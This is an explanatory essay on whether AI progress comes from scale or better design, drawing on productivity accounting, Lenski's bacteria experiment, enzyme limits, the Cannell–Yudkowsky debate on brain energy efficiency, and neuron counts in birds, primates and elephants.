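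Design still matters, since search and learning are themselves designs, and Sutton recommends them because their advantage keeps growing as computation increases. He chose striking examples and did not count how often hand-built methods stayed ahead. His essay makes a good case that scale can be the main source of gains even when designs are not near optimal, but it does not measure how much of the progress came from scale.

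### How economists measure the parts

Economists have a similar problem when they study why an industry or country produces more than it used to. They distinguish movement of the frontier from a producer's movement towards it, often with the Malmquist productivity index. Førsund (2015), in *Productivity Interpretations of the Farrell Efficiency Measures and the Malmquist Index*, credits Nishimizu and Page with introducing this distinction in 1982.

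Suppose the best furniture factories make 80 chairs per worker in one year and 100 in the next, while a less efficient factory goes from 40 to 60. The frontier moves by a factor of 1.25, and the less efficient factory's productivity rises by a factor of 1.5. That factory has gone from 50% to 60% of the frontier, so catching up contributes a factor of 1.2, and 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. If it also doubles its workforce, its output triples, but its productivity index remains 1.5, because a proportional increase in inputs and outputs should leave productivity unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the larger workforce accounts for 63% of the growth in output, the frontier's movement for 20% and catching up for 17%, so the factory grew mainly by adding resources even though it started at half the efficiency of the best.

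Some economists add a term for scale efficiency, which measures how a producer's size affects its output per unit of input. This is different from scale itself, meaning the amount of resources the producer uses. Førsund rejects the term because it does little to explain why productivity changed.

He also warns that even the basic split is not a list of causes. The calculation assigns each producer the full movement of the frontier and counts the rest as catching up. If the factory had adopted none of the new methods and stayed at 40 chairs per worker, the calculation would still assign it a factor of 1.25 for the frontier's movement, offset by a factor of 0.8 for falling behind.

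Kumar and Russell (2002), in *Technological Change, Technological Catch-up, and Capital Deepening*, applied a similar method to 57 countries between 1965 and 1990. They built the frontier from the countries that produced the most with a given amount of labour and capital. An efficiency of 0.60 means a country produced 60% of what the frontier allowed, which is a slack of about 1.7. They divided growth in output per worker into catching up to the frontier, movement of the frontier, and capital deepening, which is an increase in machinery, buildings and other capital per worker.

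| Country | Efficiency, 1965 and 1990 | Output per worker | Catching up | Frontier movement | Capital deepening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.60, 0.61 | +209% | +3% | +15% | +160% |
| Hong Kong | 0.45, 1.00 | +251% | +120% | +2% | +56% |
| United States | 1.00, 1.00 | +31% | 0% | +10% | +19% |
| Argentina | 1.00, 0.65 | +5% | −35% | +2% | +59% |

The three contributions multiply to give the change in output per worker. Japan is a real-world counterpart to case A. It began at 60% of the frontier, ended at almost the same level and tripled its output per worker, with about 85% of the growth (in logarithms) coming from capital. Capital's share was lower in the United States, at about 65%, although that country was on the frontier in both years. Hong Kong started further below the frontier than Japan and moved closer to it. Argentina started on the frontier and grew by only 5% in 25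 years, because a collapse in efficiency offset most of the gain from investment. Average efficiency across all 57 countries was about 0.65 in both years, and capital still accounted for most of the growth.

This frontier reflects only what countries in the sample achieved, and Kumar and Russell note that the true one may be higher. Sierra Leone, one of the poorest countries in the sample, scores 1.00 in both years, which puts it on the frontier. Kumar and Russell suspect that the method fails to find the true frontier where capital is very scarce. The observed frontiers of AI research may also lie below the true ones.

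Kumar and Russell also report that Hall and Jones, using a different method, found that physical and human capital explain only a modest part of the differences in productivity between countries. Better technology makes investment worthwhile and so raises capital per worker, but the usual accounts credit that rise to capital. AI may have a similar problem. If a better architecture leads developers to build larger data centres, the calculation counts the extra compute as growth in scale, even though the better design prompted it.

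### When the simple sum breaks down

Gains from scale and efficiency can't simply be added together when the efficiency improvements are scale-dependent, because the value of those improvements changes with the amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* names scale-dependent improvements, along with better data, as a likely reason measured efficiency has risen so fast.

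Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 2 at a developer's present compute and by 8 at 100 times as much. The developer adopts the method and increases compute a hundredfold, so effective compute, measured against the old method, rises by a factor of 800. We can count either change first, and both orders are valid, but they give scale different shares of the gain. If we count the method first, it contributes a factor of 2 and the extra compute contributes 400, so scale's share is 90%. If we count the compute first, it contributes 100 and the method contributes 8, so scale's share is 69%.

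Kumar and Russell faced this problem because the frontier rose by about 30% for countries with high capital per worker and hardly at all for those in the middle. The split between technology and capital therefore depended on which they counted first, and for many countries the order changed the results significantly. They took the geometric average of the two results. In the example, that would attribute a factor of 200, or 79% of the growth, to scale. The average is a reasonable convention, but it does not recover a true share, because the method and the compute produced part of the gain jointly.

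Even the speed of progress can depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs, the type of language model that Transformers replaced, grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

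Efficiency gains can also depend on compute, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete half the time. Suppose compute in case A grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, which halves its logarithmic growth rate. In the simple sum, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, because efficiency would keep rising 1.5-fold. If the growth rate of efficiency halved as well, effective compute would grow about 2.4-fold. If compute stopped growing altogether, the 23% of growth that comes from better design in the simple sum might stop too.

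## How close to optimal are evolved systems, and the brain in particular?

Evolved systems vary widely in how close they come to the limits biologists can calculate. A few enzymes work about as fast as physics allows, while a typical one is about a thousand times slower. Cannell's argument that brains have had half a billion years to evolve therefore does not by itself show that they are near their efficiency frontier. Most of the evidence about brains concerns their energy use.

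### Bacteria that keep improving

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to see how they would evolve. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold (about 6.6 generations). The conditions never change. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample, which they can revive later. To measure fitness, they mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor and let them compete for glucose. Fitness is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's, so the ancestor has a fitness of 1.

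One would expect evolution to reach a ceiling sooner in a constant environment than anywhere else. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (2019) remarks that a biologist of twenty years earlier might have predicted optimal fitness after a few thousand generations. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski tested this in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013) by fitting two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One is a hyperbola, which approaches a ceiling:

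w = 1 + 0.7007·t / (t + 4431)

The other is a power law, which has no ceiling:

w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095

Here w is fitness and t is the number of generations. The hyperbola limits fitness to 1.70, while the power law passes 1.70 at about generation 52,000 and keeps rising at a slowing rate. The power law fitted much better. When both were fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

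*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) checked the prediction with more than 1,100 new competitions. The hyperbola predicted that fitness would rise by 1.3% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The nine populations that could be tested gained 5.1% on average.

Fitness may still have a ceiling far above the present level. If the power law continues to hold, the bacteria will reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, nearly 120 years into the experiment. Improvement slows partly because a beneficial mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit. This result counts against the view that long selection soon brings a system to its frontier, but it also gives little support to hopes of rapid improvement.

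Fitness here means only success in competition. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) notes that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when grown on their own, partly because their cells are larger. The rising trend in fitness does not depend on the exact formula used. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation and found the same long-term trend, although the ranking of the populations changed at almost every time point.

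The smooth curve also gave no sign of the experiment's largest surprise, when one population began to feed on citrate. The flasks contain plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population evolved this ability, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500 one population had, and its numbers grew.

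Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested whether using citrate took one extremely rare mutation or an ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already had certain others. They revived frozen bacteria from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation had been enough, bacteria from every period should have been about equally likely to acquire it. No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, so at least one preparatory mutation must have arisen by about generation 20,000.

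Biologists call this historical contingency, and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) treats the citrate users as a well-understood case of it. After 30 years, the other 11 populations still could not use citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that a lineage also had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition from other improvements had subsided.

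The mutants gained an extra resource, citrate, rather than simply using glucose more efficiently. They still show how a long search can miss a large improvement that requires several steps in the right order. Eleven populations did not evolve the ability to use citrate in tens of thousands of generations, but that did not mean the improvement was impossible.

### Enzymes and the limits of selection

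Chemists can calculate the efficiency frontier for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. An enzyme cannot act on molecules faster than they reach it by diffusion, which limits its catalytic efficiency to roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ per molar per second. In *The moderately efficient enzyme*, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) collected measurements of several thousand enzymes and found a typical value of about 10⁵, which is 1,000 times below the lower end of that range.

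Enzymes also vary widely in efficiency. *Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon* (2025) approximates the data with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. On this curve, the diffusion limit is three standard deviations above the average, and only about one enzyme in 700 reaches it.

Juretić and Bruvo Mađarić (2026), in *Enzyme Catalytic Parameters and Evolution Across the Dissipation Plane*, note that some bacterial and human enzymes approach fundamental physical limits. *How far can you go?* (2026) lists five enzymes at or near the diffusion limit, including acetylcholinesterase, which clears away a chemical messenger after a nerve signal. The review finds no obvious chemical barrier to almost any enzyme becoming as fast. It suggests that most enzymes had little pressure to improve or became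 stuck at local optima.

Once an enzyme is fast enough not to hold up its chain of reactions, making it faster barely benefits the organism, so the pressure to improve it is weak. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* (2014) gives this as the main reason that most enzymes run far below the limit. Bar-Even and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since enzymes in the central pathways that supply a cell's energy and building materials are on average about 30 times faster than those in more specialised pathways.

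Some apparent inefficiency is a trade-off. *Evolving the naturally compromised chorismate mutase from Mycobacterium tuberculosis to top performance* (2020) reports that repeated mutation and selection in the laboratory made an unusually weak enzyme from the tuberculosis bacterium as active as the best natural versions. In the bacterium, this enzyme depends on a partner protein that responds to the amino acids the pathway produces, so it is easier to turn down when the cell has enough of them. Natural selection may have favored this control over a faster reaction.

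Selection can also be too weak to notice an improvement at all. Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist, calls the point at which this happens the drift barrier. In a finite population, chance affects which individuals leave descendants, and it overwhelms any advantage smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals that breed). The standard formula for the probability that a new mutation spreads through the whole population is

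(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where s is the mutation's effect on fitness. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by 0.001%. With N = 10,000, a common estimate for humans over the long term, it is only about 1.2 times as likely to spread as a mutation with no effect. A mutation that lowers fitness by 0.001% is about 0.8 times as likely, so selection hardly distinguishes between them. With N = 100 million, the helpful mutation is 4,000 times as likely to spread as a neutral one. Harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, so a trait stops improving at the point where selection can no longer keep them out.

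In *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012), Sung, Ackerman, Lynch and colleagues tested this idea on how accurately cells copy DNA. They found that species with smaller effective populations tend to have higher mutation rates, as one would expect if selection cannot refine their copying machinery any further.

The drift barrier probably cannot explain a very wasteful brain. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If we crudely assume that saving 1% of the body's energy raises fitness by 1%, selection would have little effect on a mutation that saved less than 0.025% of the brain's energy. A thousand flaws of that size would raise the brain's consumption by about 28%, and raising it a millionfold would take about 55,000. If the brain does waste energy on that scale, the more likely reason is that no easy series of small improvements leads to a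 better design, which is also what kept most of Lenski's bacteria from using citrate.

### How much energy does a synapse need?

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell argues that the brain is energy-efficient. If it were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, he reasons, computers could match it and then improve by about another factor of a million. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, but AI might do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, computer hardware that matched it would have little room left to improve.

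Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. He begins by comparing neurons with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, in a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. ATP synthase may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it. Neurons are younger, and each has to pump thousands of ions back across every stretch of its membrane before it can fire again.

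The size of the disagreement comes out of a short calculation. Cannell assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts and that its synapses, the junctions between neurons, handle about 10¹⁴ signals a second. Each of these synaptic events then uses

10 W / 10¹⁴ per second = 10⁻¹³ J

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature (310 K) takes at least

kT ln 2 = 1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10⁻²¹ J

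One synaptic event therefore uses enough energy to erase about 34 million bits. If each event performs only a one-bit operation, the brain uses 34 million times the minimum energy. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million would be right if each event were equivalent to about 70 erasures. Nobody knows how many bit operations an event is equivalent to, so the same energy measurement can make the brain look very efficient or very inefficient.

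In Cannell's view, a synapse stores the strength of a connection, multiplies the incoming signal by that strength, and adjusts the strength as the brain learns. Experience with artificial networks suggests to him that the stored value needs about 8 bits of precision during learning. A synapse represents this value by the number of ions that flow, rather than by a string of ones and zeros as a digital chip would.

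This kind of precision takes a lot of energy because the flow fluctuates randomly by roughly the square root of the number of ions. To distinguish 256 levels (8 bits), the fluctuation must be no more than about 1/256 of the flow, which requires about 256², or 65,536, ions. Cannell's more detailed calculation gives about 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts (1.6×10⁻²⁰ joules) each, 100,000 ions need at least 1.6×10⁻¹⁵ joules.

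| What one synaptic event is worth | Minimum energy | Brain's energy use as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing 1 bit | 3×10⁻²¹ J | 34 million |
| An 8-bit digital multiplication (16 erasures) | 5×10⁻²⁰ J | 2 million |
| A 5-bit analog multiplication (about 1,000 ions) | 1.6×10⁻¹⁷ J | 6,000 |
| An 8-bit analog multiplication (100,000 ions) | 1.6×10⁻¹⁵ J | 60 |

The table includes the 5-bit case because Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at around 5 bits. Each additional bit of precision quadruples the number of ions. He argues that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones would account for most of the energy.

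Cannell then adds the energy needed for wiring. In his model, a wire is a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and passing a bit reliably from one tile to the next takes at least about 1 electronvolt. His figures imply that a brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, with each stretch carrying about 10 bits a second, which would take about 1 watt. The synapses add about 0.2 watts, which brings the minimum to about 1.2 watts. The brain's 10 watts would be eight or nine times that, and he concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

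Cannell excludes reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, from the comparison because nobody knows how to build a practical one and they would probably have to be much larger or slower. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, is also doubtful. He says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that most statistical physicists regard logically reversible computation as a non-starter.

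### The rebuttal and the prize contest

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a writer using the name DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's claim that erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times as much energy as Landauer's formula suggests. Cannell had reasoned that a computer has to store the bit with enough energy to protect it from noise. DaemonicSigil replied that a machine can recover part of this energy when it erases the bit, and that physics requires it to lose only kT ln 2. No physical law requires multiplication to be analog, either. A digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers using the energy of 16 erasures, which is the second case in the table.

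DaemonicSigil's third objection was that moving a bit is not the same as erasing it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and its owner could recover the energy used to set it in motion. Wires in brains and chips do lose energy, but whether anyone can build better ones is an engineering question. The brain might be the most efficient computer anyone can build and still be far from the thermodynamic limit.

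In the discussion that followed, Cannell said he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and he accepted that he should state this every time. The concession matters because a practical alternative to conventional computers could avoid their limits, but not a thermodynamic limit.

Yudkowsky raised his own objection in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). About 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter carry each signal across a synapse, thousands of ions then flow into the receiving cell, and the cells have to pump everything back. He could not see how this process could be within a factor of a thousand of optimal efficiency. When Cannell explained how much a synapse has to do, Yudkowsky replied that this didn't show why the job needed thousands of molecules. Cannell's calculation has a gap here, because it shows that an analog synapse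 with 8 bits of precision needs thousands of ions but not that a brain needs such synapses.

The prize was for checking Cannell's technical claims, and the organiser offered to reward entries that advanced the debate, whoever turned out to be right. At first DaemonicSigil did not persuade the organiser, and seemed to rely on reversible computers that Cannell had already excluded. Three months later, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) named DaemonicSigil as one of four winners, with Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and the commenter spxtr. Cannell helped pay the prizes of $150 each.

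Much of the dispute was about wires. Erdil suggested looking for an ordinary cable that used less energy than Cannell's minimum, and spxtr worked out an example. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz loses 0.906 watts as heat and delivers 0.094 watts, which in theory is enough to carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of about 10. Spxtr agreed that wires on real chips typically use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but attributed this to engineering constraints.

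Byrnes explained why the picture of tiles is wrong for metal wires. When the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour and erases its own, so Landauer's principle does not set a minimum energy use for each nanometre. Nerve fibres do regenerate their signals along the way, which takes energy, but that does not make them the most energy-efficient way possible to send a signal.

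The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became "much more skeptical" of it and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain design sensible. A small contest judged by a layman can't settle a question of physics, but the cable is a clear counterexample to a universal minimum for wires. Without that minimum, Cannell's estimate that the brain is within a factor of ten is mostly unsupported, because wiring accounted for most of the 1.2 watts.

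Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also differed. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). Wolpert thought the brain's huge energy use was reason to presume that evolution had heavily optimised it. Both could be right under DaemonicSigil's distinction between engineering and physical limits.

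Jared Kaplan, another of the physicists Open Philanthropy interviewed, saw Landauer's principle mainly as a way to set an upper bound on how much a brain could be computing. A brain running on 10 watts could erase at most about 3×10²¹ bits a second. Kaplan compared this to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election, which is a valid bound but could be vastly higher than the real number.

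A related difficulty came up in the comments on the award announcement. Cannell uses Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, but Carlsmith asked how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to perform the same tasks. This can be much larger than the number of operations the tasks themselves require, just as simulating every gear in a mechanical calculator takes far more arithmetic than adding two numbers. If Cannell counts every synaptic event as useful work, he may show that the brain carries out synaptic events efficiently without showing that it thinks efficiently.

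The brain still compares well with real computers. Most chips keep their memory and processors apart, so a chip has to fetch a network's connection strengths each time it uses them. Given the energy that ordinary chips use to send signals along wires, Cannell estimates that just reading the connections of a brain-sized network 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain avoids nearly all of this energy use by storing each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it. This gives it a large advantage over existing chips, whether or not Cannell is right about the ultimate limit.

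### What energy use leaves out

Even if the brain's hardware were perfectly energy-efficient, we would still know little about how well the brain learns, because efficient hardware can run an inefficient program. For example, sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good sorting method needs about 20 million. Even on a chip that performs each comparison with the least energy physics allows, the first method would use about 25,000 times as much energy as the second.

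The strongest objection to using the energy argument in forecasts of AI is that a limit on energy per operation does not restrict how many operations better software could save. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with an AI that improves its own software on existing chips. *Brain Efficiency* itself sets aside the question of how well the brain's learned algorithms suit their tasks. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post complained that Cannell had a complete argument about hardware, but on software had only shown that human vision uses nearly as few steps as possible and then turned to current AI systems. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* similarly thought that the step to watch for was an algorithm with the brain's capabilities, however efficient the hardware was.

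Cannell replies that the selection that refined the brain's hardware also refined its wiring and learning algorithms over the same period, so evidence that the hardware is efficient makes a hugely wasteful algorithm less likely. He admits that his software argument is "softer and less quantitative", but supports it by pointing out that, long before simple scaling of neural networks worked, he expected that it would. People also learn language from far less text than current models need, which suggests that the brain's learning method is good.

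The enzymes are a reason to be cautious about this reply. The same evolutionary process produced all of them, sometimes within the same cell, yet some reach the diffusion limit while most are about a thousand times below it. How close each one came to the limit depended on how much the organism gained from a faster version and on whether small changes could lead to it. Wasting energy harms an animal every day, whereas a better way of learning might help only in some environments, and evolving it might take several changes that are useless on their own, as evolving citrate use did. Efficient hardware is therefore only weak evidence that the brain's algorithm is efficient.

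A second weakness of the energy argument is that developers may simply pay for more power. Byrnes points out that an AI system as capable as a person could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less per hour than a minimum-wage worker. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 an hour. Cannell answers that the world's entire power output, which he puts at less than 5 terawatts, would support only 250 million such systems. He agrees, though, that chip supply is a much tighter constraint at present.

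Speed is a similar case. Cannell argues that the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy, and that a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. That much power would be fatal inside a skull, but a data centre can easily supply it, so engineers can choose to use more energy to gain speed. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* mentions a comparison between birds and jet aircraft. A bird may use fewer calories per mile, but a jet is much faster and carries passengers.

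### Bird neurons

Birds also allow a more direct test of mammalian brains, because comparing two evolved brains does not depend on the theoretical minimum for a synapse. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports neuron counts for 28 bird species. The brains of parrots and songbirds contain on average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Parrots and crows also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. As a result, some have at least as many forebrain neurons as monkeys with much larger brains.

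Pigeon neurons use little glucose, which lowers the energy needed to run so many of them. For *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) injected pigeons with a radioactive form of glucose and used a PET scanner to track how fast the brain took it up. In awake pigeons, the brain used about 27 micromoles of glucose per minute for every 100 grams of tissue. That is about 1.9×10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron per minute, roughly a third of the average for mammals.

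If a pigeon's neuron does as much as a mammal's, mammals have about threefold slack in energy per neuron. But the measurement covers only how much energy a neuron uses, not how much it does. The two pigeon figures together imply about 150 million neurons per gram of brain, compared with about 60 million in a human brain, so pigeons probably save at least part of the energy by having smaller neurons, which may have fewer synapses. If a pigeon's neurons had a third as many synapses as a mammal's, and each synapse were equally active, the energy per synaptic event would be the same and the apparent slack would disappear.

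Small neurons probably involve a trade-off. A flying animal benefits more than most from a light brain, so selection for small neurons may have been stronger in birds. Thin nerve fibres save space and energy but carry signals more slowly, which matters little across a pigeon's brain but much more across an elephant's. Birds also have warmer bodies than most mammals, which may reduce the energy needed to produce nerve signals, although keeping warm uses energy elsewhere. A mammal with a bird's small neurons but not its other traits might be worse off.

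Still, some of the difference could be inefficiency in mammalian brains. Mammals have evolved separately from birds for so long that they may be stuck at a local optimum, unable to reach the birds' design even if it would serve them better. Crows match apes on some tests of planning and tool use with brains that weigh around 10 grams, which is hard to explain if their neurons do only a third as much work as mammals' do. But those tests cover a small part of what an ape can do. A better comparison would match birds and mammals on a wide range of tasks and measure how much energy their whole brains use.

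If the entire threefold difference were due to inefficiency, it would fit Cannell's picture of the brain much better than Yudkowsky's. But evolution produced both designs, so comparing them cannot reveal inefficiencies that birds and mammals share.

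## Did human intelligence come from a bigger primate brain or a better one?

The human brain looks mostly like an enlarged primate brain, but primates could enlarge their brains efficiently because of a design change much older than humans. Human intelligence therefore seems to come partly from growth and partly from design. It is hard to estimate how much each contributed, because the best evidence is neuron counts, which don't show how neurons connect, and because people also learn from one another far more than other animals do.

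### Counting neurons in soup

Textbooks long put the human brain at 100 billion neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls asking senior colleagues where the figure came from, and none could name an original source. Her laboratory had by then developed a faster way to count neurons, which she explains in an interview (Muehlhauser 2014, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*).

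Researchers can count the cells in a preserved brain by dissolving it in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, floating in a known volume of liquid. They stain the nuclei, count those in a small sample under a microscope, and scale the count up to the full volume. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei is the number of cells. A second stain marks the nuclei of neurons. If the liquid fills one litre, and a millionth of a litre contains 170,000 nuclei, half of them from neurons, then the brain had 170 billion cells, of which 85 billion were neurons.

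In stereology, the older method, researchers cut the brain into thin slices and count cells in samples from each region. This can take more than a week for one mouse brain, while the soup method takes a few hours for a small brain and about a month for a human one. But the soup method destroys all information about where the cells were and how they connected.

To find out whether the human brain is unusual, Herculano-Houzel worked out how neuron number relates to brain mass in other primates. She then predicted how many neurons a primate brain and a rodent brain would each have at 1.5 kg, and compared both predictions with the human count by Azevedo and colleagues (2009).

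| Neurons in a 1.5 kg brain | Rodent (predicted) | Primate (predicted) | Human (counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

The human brain's total number of neurons is within 8% of the prediction for a primate brain of its size, and seven times the prediction for a rodent brain. The match with primates is looser than it looks, because at the low end of Goriely's range, 61 billion, the human brain would have a third fewer neurons than predicted. The human cortex also has 36% fewer neurons than predicted, which Herculano-Houzel describes as slightly below expectations. Both discrepancies count against the view that humans have an exceptional number of neurons for their brain size.

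### Why primates can afford so many neurons

In both rodents and primates, brain mass is proportional to N^b, where N is the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel's exponents are 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates, so ten times as many neurons require about 35 times the brain mass in rodents but only about 11 times in primates. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Shulman rounds the exponents to 1.6 and 1.1, which give about 40 and 13. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh about 35 kg, nearly four times as much as a blue whale's.

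Rodent brains grow so fast because their neurons get larger as they become more numerous. In primates, the average size of a neuron, including all its branches, hardly changes. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer this from how densely the neurons are packed. They compare it to a bowl of peaches, where fewer stones mean larger peaches.

Their review of 41 species also suggests when the change happened. In the cerebral cortex, the exponent was about 1.69 across non-primates and 1.09 in primates. Since distantly related groups share the steeper rule, early mammals probably followed it too. A later change in the primate line then nearly stopped neurons from growing larger as the cortex gained more of them. Primates and rodents separated about 90 million years ago, and the shallower rule holds for primates in general, so the change must have come long before humans existed.

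In *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel calls this the "primate advantage". It is a scale-dependent improvement because it increases with brain size. An owl monkey has 1.7 times as many neurons as an agouti, a rodent with a brain of similar size. At 1.5 kg, a primate brain would have nearly eight times as many neurons as a rodent brain.

A capybara, the largest living rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, and a person has about 54 times as many. Enlarging the capybara's brain to human size would multiply its neurons by roughly 7.5, and then changing the design would multiply them by another 7.2, so scale would account for about half of the increase, measured logarithmically. If the design changes first, it contributes a factor of 3.4 and growth contributes 16, which raises scale's share to about 70%. People did not descend from capybaras, but the example shows how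 a design change can increase the number of neurons gained from growth.

More neurons are an advantage only if small neurons do about as much as large ones, which is uncertain in both primates and birds. Behaviour gives some evidence that they do. The capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than the capybara but more than twice as many neurons, and a much richer repertoire of behaviour. Macaques also seem more flexible than cows and horses, whose brains are four or five times as large, though Herculano-Houzel acknowledges that this last comparison is anecdotal.

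Although each neuron uses little energy, she argues that our ancestors could not have fed so many without a major change in diet, and that cooking provided it. If she is right, a new supply of energy allowed the human brain to grow, much as more chips and electricity allow developers to train larger models.

### The elephant's brain

An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's, so Herculano-Houzel needed to explain why elephants are not cleverer than people. She predicted that elephants would have fewer neurons than people. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in one adult male African elephant, three times the human number.

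However, 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. This elephant had 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals. Its cortex had more than twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

The extra neurons may control the trunk. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* (2025) offers a little support for this. African elephants, which can pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, have a cerebellum about 15% larger in relative terms than that of Asian elephants, which tend to wrap the trunk around things.

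Herculano-Houzel concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits an animal's cognitive abilities, provided the cerebellum has enough to support it. This is plausible, but she settled on it after seeing the elephant's neuron count. Her group had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide, and by that measure the elephant should be far cleverer than a person. The elephant count contradicted that proposal and led to the new one, which needs testing on other large brains.

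### Where the key innovation came

In a longer conversation before the 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Christiano thought the main difference was brain size, or the number of neurons. Yudkowsky thought extra neurons help an animal only if its neural algorithms can use them.

According to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who took part in both discussions, Yudkowsky thought the key innovation came somewhere between the dinosaurs and an early primate or bird, whose descendants could then benefit more from larger brains. He also expected many smaller improvements in brain circuitry as the human line developed, and did not claim that one great breakthrough separated humans from chimpanzees.

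His main evidence is that large animals did not become intelligent first. Extra brain tissue would have used a smaller share of a large dinosaur's food than of a person's. If adding neurons were enough, evolution should have produced very clever dinosaurs. Since it did not, their neural algorithms probably made poor use of extra neurons.

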